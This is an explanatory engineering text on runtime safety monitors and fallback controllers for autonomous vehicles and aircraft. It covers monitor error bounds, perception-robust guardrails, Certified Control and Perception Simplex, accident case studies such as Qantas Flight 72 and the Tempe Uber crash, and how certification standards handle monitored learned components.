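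A perception network can also miss an obstacle altogether, and no safety margin is large enough to cover that error. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes that had official investigation reports. In three of them, the driving software failed to detect a lorry or a roadside crash cushion. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

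### When two situations look alike

Suppose part of a camera image is a pale patch, which could be bright sky or the side of a white lorry across the road. Driving on is safe if it is sky but not if it is a lorry. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any monitor can handle such a case. It involves three quantities:

- α is the highest acceptable probability that the monitor allows an unsafe command when the lorry is there.
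- β is the probability that the monitor refuses to let the car drive on when there is only sky.
- δ measures how distinguishable the two situations are. It is the largest difference the lorry can make to the probability of any event in the monitor's data. If δ is 0, the data look the same in both situations, and if δ is 1, the monitor can always tell them apart.

The limit is

α + β + δ ≥ 1

When the lorry is there, the monitor allows the car to drive on with probability at most α. Replacing the lorry with clear sky can raise that probability by at most δ. The monitor therefore allows the car to drive on under a clear sky with probability at most α + δ, and so refuses with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

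If α is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the monitor must refuse a safe command at least 89 per cent of the time. At that δ, even the best possible test would correctly tell sky from lorry only 55 per cent of the time if both were equally likely. Reducing needless refusals to 5 per cent with the same α would require a δ of at least 0.94.

Better software cannot avoid this limit, but more data may raise δ. If the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors, the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of measurements. If the lorry shifts each measurement by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the monitor needs at least 354 measurements to reach a δ of 0.94, which takes nearly 18 seconds at 20 per second. More measurements do not help if both situations produce exactly the same readings.

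The machine can still be safe without resolving the ambiguity. One option is to exclude the dangerous situation at design time, for example by running the machine on a fenced track that no lorry can enter, so that the pale patch cannot be a lorry.

Another option is to allow only commands that are safe in both situations. Suppose an obstacle may or may not be 8 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 3.5 metres per second. With a half-second control period, the vehicle can coast for one period and still have room to stop. This lets the sensors measure from closer range, but if the doubt remains, the vehicle then has to brake almost fully.

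When no proposed command is safe in both situations, the monitor switches to the fallback controller. This works only if the fallback is safe in both. Emergency braking on a motorway, for example, is safe only if the drivers behind can stop. Wan and colleagues note that designers who deliberately accept some risk of an accident have further options.

### Guardrails that allow for measurement error

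A guardrail can allow for a limited error by testing each command against every state that fits the measurements. In the wall example, the barrier condition with γ = 1 permitted commands up to −0.46 at 8 metres and 3.5 metres per second. If the distance could be wrong by 0.2 metres and the speed by 0.1 metres per second, the worst case is 7.8 metres and 3.6 metres per second, and the limit drops to −0.63. With errors of 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second, the limit is −1.25, which requires more braking than the brakes can supply.

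When a neural network estimates the machine's state from images, engineers first have to find out how large its error could be. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) calculate this while the machine runs, assuming that noise or an attacker may have changed each pixel by up to a fixed amount. In each control period, a verification program bounds what the network could output for any image within that amount of the one received. Adding the network's ordinary estimation error gives a box that contains the true state.

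The guardrail then uses precomputed Hamilton-Jacobi values. It lets the optimiser's command through if every point in the box would lead to a safe next state, whatever the disturbance. Otherwise, it chooses the command with the best worst-case result.

In a simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimated its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. When the team manipulated the images, the unprotected aircraft left the runway, but the aircraft protected by GUARDIAN stayed on it. Each GUARDIAN calculation took about 0.032 seconds, which fits within the 0.1-second control period.

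For about three metres of the route, the box extended beyond the safe set, so no command was provably safe from every point in it. The guardrail commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which was correct because it made the aircraft safer from any position in the part of the box near the edge. All 100,000 simulated paths that fitted the observations stayed on the runway.

If the box had reached both edges of the runway, a turn away from one edge could have taken the aircraft over the other. The safety proof assumes that the box never reaches both edges, and the system has to check that assumption while it runs. The proof also covers only one control input at a time. It relies on calibration to establish the network's error on unaltered images, and a scene unlike those in the calibration data could produce a larger error.

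Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three earlier barrier-function methods on a machine with a single state variable. Two were more cautious than necessary, and the third let the machine leave its permitted range. When they doubled the sensor error, one of the cautious methods could no longer find a command that met its condition. GUARDIAN kept the machine in range, but like other Hamilton-Jacobi methods, it is practical only for machines with few state variables.

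Barrier functions are easier to use on larger machines. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) developed two versions that tolerate larger errors. One searches for the worst effect estimation error could have on the machine's predicted motion, and the other replaces the search with a learned term. The learned version guided a four-legged robot through a field of obstacles despite position errors that had caused collisions with an ordinary barrier-function guardrail in use. But it puts a learned component inside the trusted part, and their theoretical analysis covers the version with the search.

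*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes a different approach, based on simulating the fallback controller. It defines a smaller safe set for the estimated state, chosen so that if the estimate is in this set, the true state is in the real safe set.

The worst-case state can also be an input to the optimiser. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares the two uses for small drones with poor satellite navigation. One design corrects the learned policy's commands, while the other changes the observations the policy receives. Changing the observations may make a policy more careful, but safety then depends on how the policy responds, so the separation theorem no longer applies.

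### Certified Control

These guardrails cannot compensate for an obstacle that the network fails to detect. Jackson and colleagues argue that giving the monitor its own, simpler perception software is unlikely to solve this problem, because a monitor simple enough to verify would probably miss real dangers or constantly interrupt safe driving.

Their example is a car in falling snow. Its LiDAR sensor measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect them too. If the monitor brakes only when at least a tenth of the reflections come from nearby, it misses a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. If the threshold is much lower, it brakes for snow. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle is harder to verify.

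In Certified Control, the untrusted software does this work and must then supply evidence that the road is clear. As in Sha's sorting example, checking the answer is much easier than finding it. The evidence, called a *certificate*, contains the proposed action and selected sensor readings. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the untrusted software can leave readings out but cannot invent them.

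A LiDAR reflection from far away shows that nothing blocked the beam on its way there. The monitor therefore checks that:

- no point is closer than the car's stopping distance;
- the points extend across the full width and height of the space the car is about to drive through;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

Suppose the largest permitted gap is 20 centimetres in each direction, and a pedestrian 40 centimetres wide is standing within the stopping distance. If the certificate includes reflections from the pedestrian, it fails the distance check. If the untrusted software has mistaken those reflections for snow, removing them leaves a gap at least 40 centimetres wide, and the certificate fails the gap check. Removing a few scattered snowflakes leaves only small gaps, so the car can continue.

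The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates from which the controller had removed the confetti. The team then made the controller wrongly remove plastic cables that represented fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produced the certificate, including its libraries. The team proved by hand that the monitor's code matched its specification, and used an automatic prover to check the geometric argument for rows of up to about 100 points.

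The printed specification nevertheless has a gap. The certificate lists the rows of points and their heights separately, but the monitor never checks that the two lists have the same length. Faulty software could send two heights, one for the top of the lane and one for the bottom, but only one row of genuine points, along the top. The certificate would pass every check even though no points covered the space below that row. Comparing the lengths of the lists would fix this.

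The certificate also contains the stopping distance, the lane's edges and the largest permitted gap. The trusted part has to set or check these values itself, because a false stopping distance of one metre would make almost any road look clear. The experiments used a fixed stopping distance based on the car's top speed.

The monitor also relies on the sensor, the brakes and the low-level controller without checking them. The LiDAR prototype did not yet sign its points, but in a timing test, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds. Even a valid certificate rules out only obstacles that exceed both the width and height limits, so a thin pole could go undetected. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

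Evidence from cameras is weaker. For lane markings, the monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. It caught several mistakes by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, but also rejected a line because the paint had faded. A streak of sunlight on a concrete barrier could pass these checks. LiDAR points can show whether a line is on the ground, but then the software that locates the ground must also be trusted.

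### Perception Simplex

In Perception Simplex, Bansal and colleagues give the monitor its own perception software, which only has to locate obstacles, not identify them, to avoid a collision. This software is a classical LiDAR algorithm called Depth Clustering, which runs beside the learned detector. The safety layer brakes if Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed and that the car might hit.

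The algorithm takes the points hit by a vertical column of laser beams and, starting with the lowest, calculates the slope between each point and the next. Suppose the sensor is 2.2 metres above a flat road and one beam hits the road 20 metres away. The next beam would reach the road at 25 metres, but an obstacle at 21 metres stops it 35 centimetres above the ground. The slope between the two points is about 19 degrees, which is above the 10-degree threshold, so the algorithm classifies the upper point as part of an obstacle.

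On level ground, the detector always detects an upright obstacle that two successive beams hit. The slope is zero along the road, some angle θ from the road to the lower point on the obstacle, and 90 degrees between the two points on the obstacle. The slope therefore changes by θ and then by 90 − θ. One of these changes must be at least 45 degrees, which is enough for detection.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) used this kind of reasoning to calculate the smallest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect at each distance. For the sensor on Waymo's self-driving cars, that obstacle was less than half a metre tall at every distance up to 75 metres. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapted the calculation for air taxis.

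The detection distance determines how fast the car may drive. If *D* is the distance available for stopping, *a* the braking rate and *L* the delay before braking, the limit is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

When *a* is 1 and *L* is 0, this becomes the wall's speed limit, √(2D). Bansal and colleagues simulated a car with a coarser sensor, which was certain to detect an obstacle 0.75 metres high from about 21 metres away. With braking at 7.5 metres per second per second and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. But their slowest measured computing times add up to 48 milliseconds. That delay would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second, and any wait for new sensor data would lower it further.

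The team ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. In one of the three configurations, they removed this vehicle from the learned detector's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the beginning.

They also tested the detector on 16 recorded Waymo scenes. In an automatic comparison with the reference labels, it detected 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that it had detected those too. In 153 cases the reference label was wrong, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two objects. This is good evidence that the detector works in clear weather, but consecutive frames often show the same vehicle, so the test covers far fewer than 7,565 independent cases.

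Fog and haze scatter the laser light. Haze typically reduces the sensor's range to a tenth, and dense fog to a hundredth. For the simulated car, this would lower the speed limit to about 12.1 metres per second in haze and 3.6 in fog. The safety layer therefore needs a measure of the sensor's current range, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods.

A system can also fail to detect that poor visibility has degraded it. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an engineering analysis of such failures, and of failures to warn the driver appropriately, in an estimated 3.2 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software. The opening notice lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

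Perception Simplex guarantees only that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle that the learned detector has missed. Once the learned detector reports the obstacle, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the planner then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer on the road, where hitting the deer might be safer than swerving into traffic. Their safety layer cannot compare those risks, so another monitor has to protect against bad planning.

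### Synergistic Simplex

The safety layer in Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the safety layer and the unverified layer exchange information.

When the safety layer finds a missed obstacle, it can send the obstacle's position to the planner and request a new plan. It checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is also unsafe. This feedback does not weaken the separation, because the safety layer checks every plan in the same way.

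The safety layer also uses the learned software's lane lines to decide how to respond to a missed obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further to the side.

The team tested the use of lane lines in a driving simulator by making the learned software ignore a parked obstacle. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane:

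| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Collisions, obstacle in next lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane lines only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Completed runs took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds without one. With the obstacle in its own lane, the car stopped safely but never finished the route. The learned software in this simulator could not accept new constraints, so the team tested replanning in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes. The team has not yet tested both links together. The experiments also assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane lines.

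### Does the exchange weaken the separation?

Using learned lane lines appears to break the rule that information from the optimiser may only shrink the set of permitted commands. The lane lines enlarge the set, because the car may now drive past obstacles for which Perception Simplex would have braked. If the learned software wrongly places a lorry in the next lane, the safety layer only releases the accelerator.

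The team answers that a car with wrong lane lines is already in danger, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. Perception Simplex never protected against that, or against failed brakes. Its guarantee covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. In those cases the lane lines are correct, and Synergistic Simplex gives the same protection.

They therefore allow the safety layer to use a learned function only if it is *independent* of the learned obstacle detector, meaning that neither receives information from the other, even indirectly. If the function fed the learned detector, one fault could cause errors in both detectors.

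If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that wrong lane lines cause an accident directly, and f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes one when no safety layer intervenes. Let f₃ be the probability that the wrong lane lines mislead the safety layer. When both functions fail, the probability of an accident is:

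| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 0.56 |
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 0.92 |

With these illustrative values, the risk is almost three times that of Perception Simplex, an increase Bansal and colleagues call marginal. How much the increase matters depends on how often both functions fail together. The definition of independence does not rule out a common cause. In the driving simulator, a single learned model produced both the lane lines and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare or an unfamiliar road could therefore cause errors in both at once.

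The separation is therefore weaker than in Perception Simplex. Engineers can still replace the learned obstacle detector without repeating the safety argument, but a new lane detector needs its own evidence. The safety layer could obtain some of that evidence during operation by checking the lane lines as Certified Control does, although Certified Control's lane checks are less reliable than its LiDAR check for a clear road.

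## How have such safety layers performed in service?

Most of the long service record comes from safety layers around human pilots, human drivers and conventional software. The ways these layers fail carry over to learned optimisers, because a safety layer does not look inside the controller it supervises. A false sensor reading or a disabled fallback does the same damage whatever the controller is. Success rates carry over less well, because a learned optimiser may need correcting far more often than a trained pilot.

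### Auto GCAS on the F-16

On 5 May 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness in an F-16 on a training flight. In Hobbs and colleagues' account, the student had been turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

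Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a human in the optimiser's place. It predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and takes over if that path would enter a buffer around the terrain on its stored map. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. A fixed manoeuvre needs little computing, engineers can verify it in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres.

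The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL article gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports continuing work to expand and upgrade the system but gives no newer count.

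These totals leave out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up needlessly, so they cannot give a success rate. AFRL says that flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the 98 per cent figure is a claim about what the system can do, and 11 rescued aircraft are too few to confirm it.

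Even a confirmed 98 per cent success rate would be less reassuring for a learned optimiser than for a pilot. If the optimiser needed rescuing a thousand times as often, the same layer would leave a thousand times as many crashes.

### Why preventing collisions came third

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking looks backwards for a collision-avoidance system, but report that it was critical to getting the system accepted.

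"Do no harm" means, among other things, that the manoeuvre must leave the aircraft controllable and that the pilot can interrupt it. Under "do not interfere", the pilot has an off switch and can choose between two modes, one with normal buffers and one with smaller buffers for flying low.

These two requirements also explain why Auto GCAS must not act in the situations mentioned earlier. For example, if the navigation unit is faulty, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

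The developers also had to define a needless intervention, which they took to be one that came before an alert pilot would have acted. To measure this, they used the *time available*, which is how much longer the system could wait and still just clear the ground. In the wall example, the vehicle is 8 metres away and moving at 3.5 metres per second. It could coast another 1.875 metres before it had to brake fully, so its time available is 0.54 seconds.

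In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, they rated the timing, their anxiety and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre had been. The developers derived a threshold of 1.5 seconds from the results, and a takeover with less time available than that does not count as needless.

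The system therefore has 1.5 seconds to act. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet per second on average, so it fell at least 1,350 feet in that time. In a gentle descent of 100 feet per second, it would fall only 150 feet. The combined errors in the map, the measured altitude and the predicted manoeuvre must be smaller than this distance, which is why the requirements also cover the accuracy of the terrain data. The pilots in the study were awake and expecting to pull up, so the threshold reflects when alert people become uneasy and does not show that a recovery begun inside the window will succeed.

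In a psychological study of the system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Suppose an F-16 would hit the ground once in 100,000 hours without the system, and the system pulls up needlessly once in 10,000. Ten out of every eleven pull-ups would then be false, and most pilots would experience only false ones. If pilots responded by leaving the system off half the time, a system that prevents 98 per cent of crashes when on would prevent only 49 per cent overall, and would save far fewer people than one that prevented 90 per cent and stayed on.

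The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction because a false alarm barely inconveniences passengers. Pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could switch it off, its manoeuvre was familiar, their display showed symbols for it and they knew it was 98 per cent reliable.

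### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an airliner's protection system caused the kind of harm that the first Auto GCAS requirement is meant to prevent. A Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured.

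The cause involved the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In cruise, an A330's angle of attack is usually 2 to 3 degrees. When the flight control computers calculate that the angle is too large, they push the nose down, whatever the pilot does with the stick.

Three units supplied the computers with this angle, each from its own sensor. On Flight 72, the first unit began to send brief false values of 50.6 degrees and marked them as valid, while the other two worked normally. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which would have excluded the false one. For the angle of attack, they averaged the values from the first two units, because the second and third sensors sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the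 air, both could be wrong, and the middle value could then come from one of them even though the sensor on the left was correct.

The software had other protection against false values, which the ATSB explains in detail:

1. If either of the first two units differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a unit's value stayed wrong for more than one second, the computers rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
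3. After the 1.2 seconds, the computers took one new average without comparing it with the middle value.

On Flight 72, the first spike started the 1.2-second wait but was too short for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike was present when the wait ended, so the computers included it in the average. The other unit correctly gave 2.3 degrees, but the average was about 26 degrees.

Two protective functions then moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, by a combined 10 degrees. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but this had no effect for almost two seconds. The pitch-down threw nearly everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

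Each of the aircraft's three primary flight computers had two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels had the gap. After the first pitch-down, a disagreement between the channels caused the system to transfer control of the elevators to another computer, which later produced the same error.

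The gap came from an attempt to fix a different problem. During a test flight in December 1991, the sensors on the right were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus redesigned the software and added the 1.2-second wait. In its safety assessment, Airbus had already identified the danger of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it found was two units giving false data at once, with a calculated probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

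The faulty unit probably produced many of the false values by attaching one measurement's label to another's value. The message checks described earlier might not catch this, because a checksum calculated after the mistake would still match. The ATSB never established what triggered the fault.

This failure violated the assumption that the monitor's estimate contains the machine's true state. The captain was flying by hand, and a perfect optimiser in his place would have been just as powerless. An override like Auto GCAS's would have helped him, but would also have weakened the protection against a pilot pulling the aircraft into a real stall.

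The ATSB found no other such event in 28 million flight hours, a rate within the limit regulators set for a failure of this severity. Airbus had aimed for less than one such event in a billion hours. If the design had met that target, the chance of an event in 28 million hours would have been about 3 per cent. One accident is not enough to establish the true rate, but it suggests the assessment was too optimistic. According to the ATSB, Airbus has since redesigned the software so that false data from any one unit no longer affects it.

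### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Of these cases, this one comes closest to involving a learned optimiser, since such driving systems rely on machine learning. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two layers of protection that could have helped.

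The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

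The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the car braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

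The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency. A rough calculation shows what braking from that moment could have achieved:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Braking within both of Uber's limits | More than 30 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once, Uber's limit on braking force | About 17 mph |
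| 9 m/s² at once, roughly what the car could achieve on that road | Stops just short |

Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the last two rows are slightly optimistic, but a slower car would also have given the woman more time to walk clear. The second row is so poor because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2. As in the wall example, a rate limit that makes sense for ordinary driving still applied to the emergency response.

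The other layer was Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between braking commands from two sources.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to pass. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, and the car's speed was at the top of the range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. But when the British testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either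 avoided it or slowed down significantly.

Emergency braking was suppressed in one system and disabled in the other, so the operator was the only remaining fallback. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

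It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. People monitor automation badly, and they get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and in the autumn of 2017 the company had cut the crew from two people to one. The assumption that a fallback is available whenever the monitor needs it proved false.

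The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable, since a system under development will raise false alarms. Auto GCAS delays its response for the same reason, but it calculates how long it can safely wait and then carries out the full manoeuvre. Uber's system waited one second even when only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with its radars on a different frequency, so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also phased out the delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a crash it could not avoid.

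### The Toyota dispute

Investigators of Flight 72 and the Tempe crash had detailed recordings of what each machine did. The dispute over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars centred on whether the electronics had failed at all.

These Toyota cars had an electronic throttle, the kind of system that the E-Gas concept is designed to monitor. Expert witnesses testified in court that the throttle control and its safeguards shared a point of failure. If so, the assumption of freedom from interference did not hold, because a single fault could open the throttle and also disable the software meant to close it.

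NASA engineers examined Toyota's electronics for the US government and published *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* in February 2011. The report covers tests of the throttle control and the effects of hypothetical faults. In a U.S. Department of Transportation statement, NASA's Michael Kirsch said the team had found "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The government did identify two mechanical causes, sticking accelerator pedals and pedals that became trapped.

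The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, went further than NASA. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying that there was no electronic cause, "Period." But tests can easily miss a fault that occurs once in a billion hours. If ten million cars each drove 300 hours a year, such a fault would still happen about three times a year.

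Critics also questioned the investigation's openness. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agency and NASA had reached their conclusions.

NASA's finding and the court testimony do not directly contradict each other. NASA looked for evidence that electronics had caused the reported accelerations, while the testimony concerned whether the design allowed one fault to defeat both the control and its safeguards. A design can have such a weakness that has never caused a crash, so the testimony does not by itself refute NASA's finding. NASA's failure to find an electronic cause also does not show that the safeguards were independent.

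A temporary fault may also leave no trace in the faulty unit. The unit that failed on Flight 72 worked normally after a restart, and investigators needed the flight recorder to reconstruct its errors. After the NASA study, NHTSA considered requiring event data recorders in all passenger vehicles.

It also considered requiring a brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake while the throttle is open. Such an override does not have to detect why the throttle is open. But if it runs in the same software as the throttle control, a single fault could disable both.

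## Who builds this way now, and what do certifiers accept?

A monitor and a fallback controller add cost, so in return manufacturers want to be allowed to provide less evidence about the optimiser. Road and aviation standards both allow this if the trusted part is independent of the optimiser. The dispute at Toyota was also about independence.

### Splitting a requirement between two components

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, calls its method *decomposition*. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, give them to separate components, and may then develop at least one of the components to a lower grade. QM stands for ordinary quality management, which ranks below ASIL A. The standard permits these splits:

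| Original grade | Both components carry a grade | One component carries the full grade |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, or B + B | D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A | C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A | B + QM |
| ASIL A | none | A + QM |

Suppose keeping the vehicle from hitting the wall is an ASIL D requirement. With a D + QM split, engineers develop the monitor, switch and fallback controller to ASIL D, and the optimiser can be ordinary QM software. These three ASIL D parts must meet the original requirement by themselves, so a monitor that misses some dangerous commands doesn't qualify.

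The two components must also be independent. This is stricter than freedom from interference because it also rules out a single cause that makes both fail. If the optimiser and the monitor run in fully separated partitions but read the same distance sensor, neither can disturb the other, but both are wrong when the sensor reports 10 metres instead of 8. Engineers therefore have to search for shared sensors, power supplies, clocks and software libraries, and for misunderstandings common to both specifications.

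Some obligations stay at the original grade whatever the split, including integration testing of the two components and the targets for random hardware failures.

### The aviation standard for runtime assurance

Aviation has a standard for runtime assurance, F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017. The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still active. It was written for drones, with the expectation that parts of it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. It allows a person to act as either the optimiser or the fallback controller.

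The standard calls the optimiser the "complex function" and surrounds it with four kinds of trusted component:

- The **input manager** checks incoming data and passes on only what the other trusted components may use.
- The **safety monitor** watches the aircraft, the optimiser or both, and decides which of them should have control.
- The **switch** carries out that decision.
- One or more **recovery functions** keep the aircraft safe after a takeover. These are the fallback controllers.

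The basic Simplex design has no input manager. One of an input manager's jobs is to compare independent measurements using known models of how the aircraft behaves. For example, if a drone's altitude reading jumps by 300 metres in a tenth of a second, the reading must be wrong, because no drone climbs at three kilometres per second.

ASTM requires the trusted components to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues written while the standard's second edition was still being balloted, explains how to find that level. Engineers first determine what level the optimiser's job would need if nothing supervised it, and the components that supervise it must then meet the same level. For example, if a wrong steering command could destroy the aircraft, the job is Level A, so the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller must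 also meet Level A.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, give several reasons for working this way. Some algorithms behave too unpredictably for conventional certification. Other products may be good but lack the development records that DO-178C requires, such as car components with a long service history whose source code is unavailable. The second edition also had the stated aim of letting manufacturers upgrade the optimiser after certification with as little change to the approval as possible.

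In return, engineers have to show *coverage*, meaning that in every condition where the optimiser may operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback controller can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a drone's optimiser is meant to fly at up to 30 metres per second, and the monitor works at all those speeds, but the fallback controller can recover the drone only below 20. The engineers must then either improve the fallback controller or limit the optimiser to speeds below 20.

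The worked examples in the standard show how much the fallback can vary. A software specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, contributed the example of a learning autopilot for small aircraft, which has an automatic recovery function and the pilot as a second fallback. An experimental aircraft with a neural network in its flight controls relies on a safety pilot. The German Aerospace Center's cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, a crude fallback that is tolerable because the drone flies over unpopulated land.

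The standard describes an architecture but does not grant approval. An applicant has to turn it into requirements for a particular aircraft, verify them and persuade the authority. When the second edition appeared, ASTM noted that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones that contain such functions.

### How much credit a monitor can earn

Aircraft development guidelines suggest that a Level A system can consist of a Level C component that performs the system's function and a Level A monitor that checks that component. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, provide a mathematical basis for such rules.

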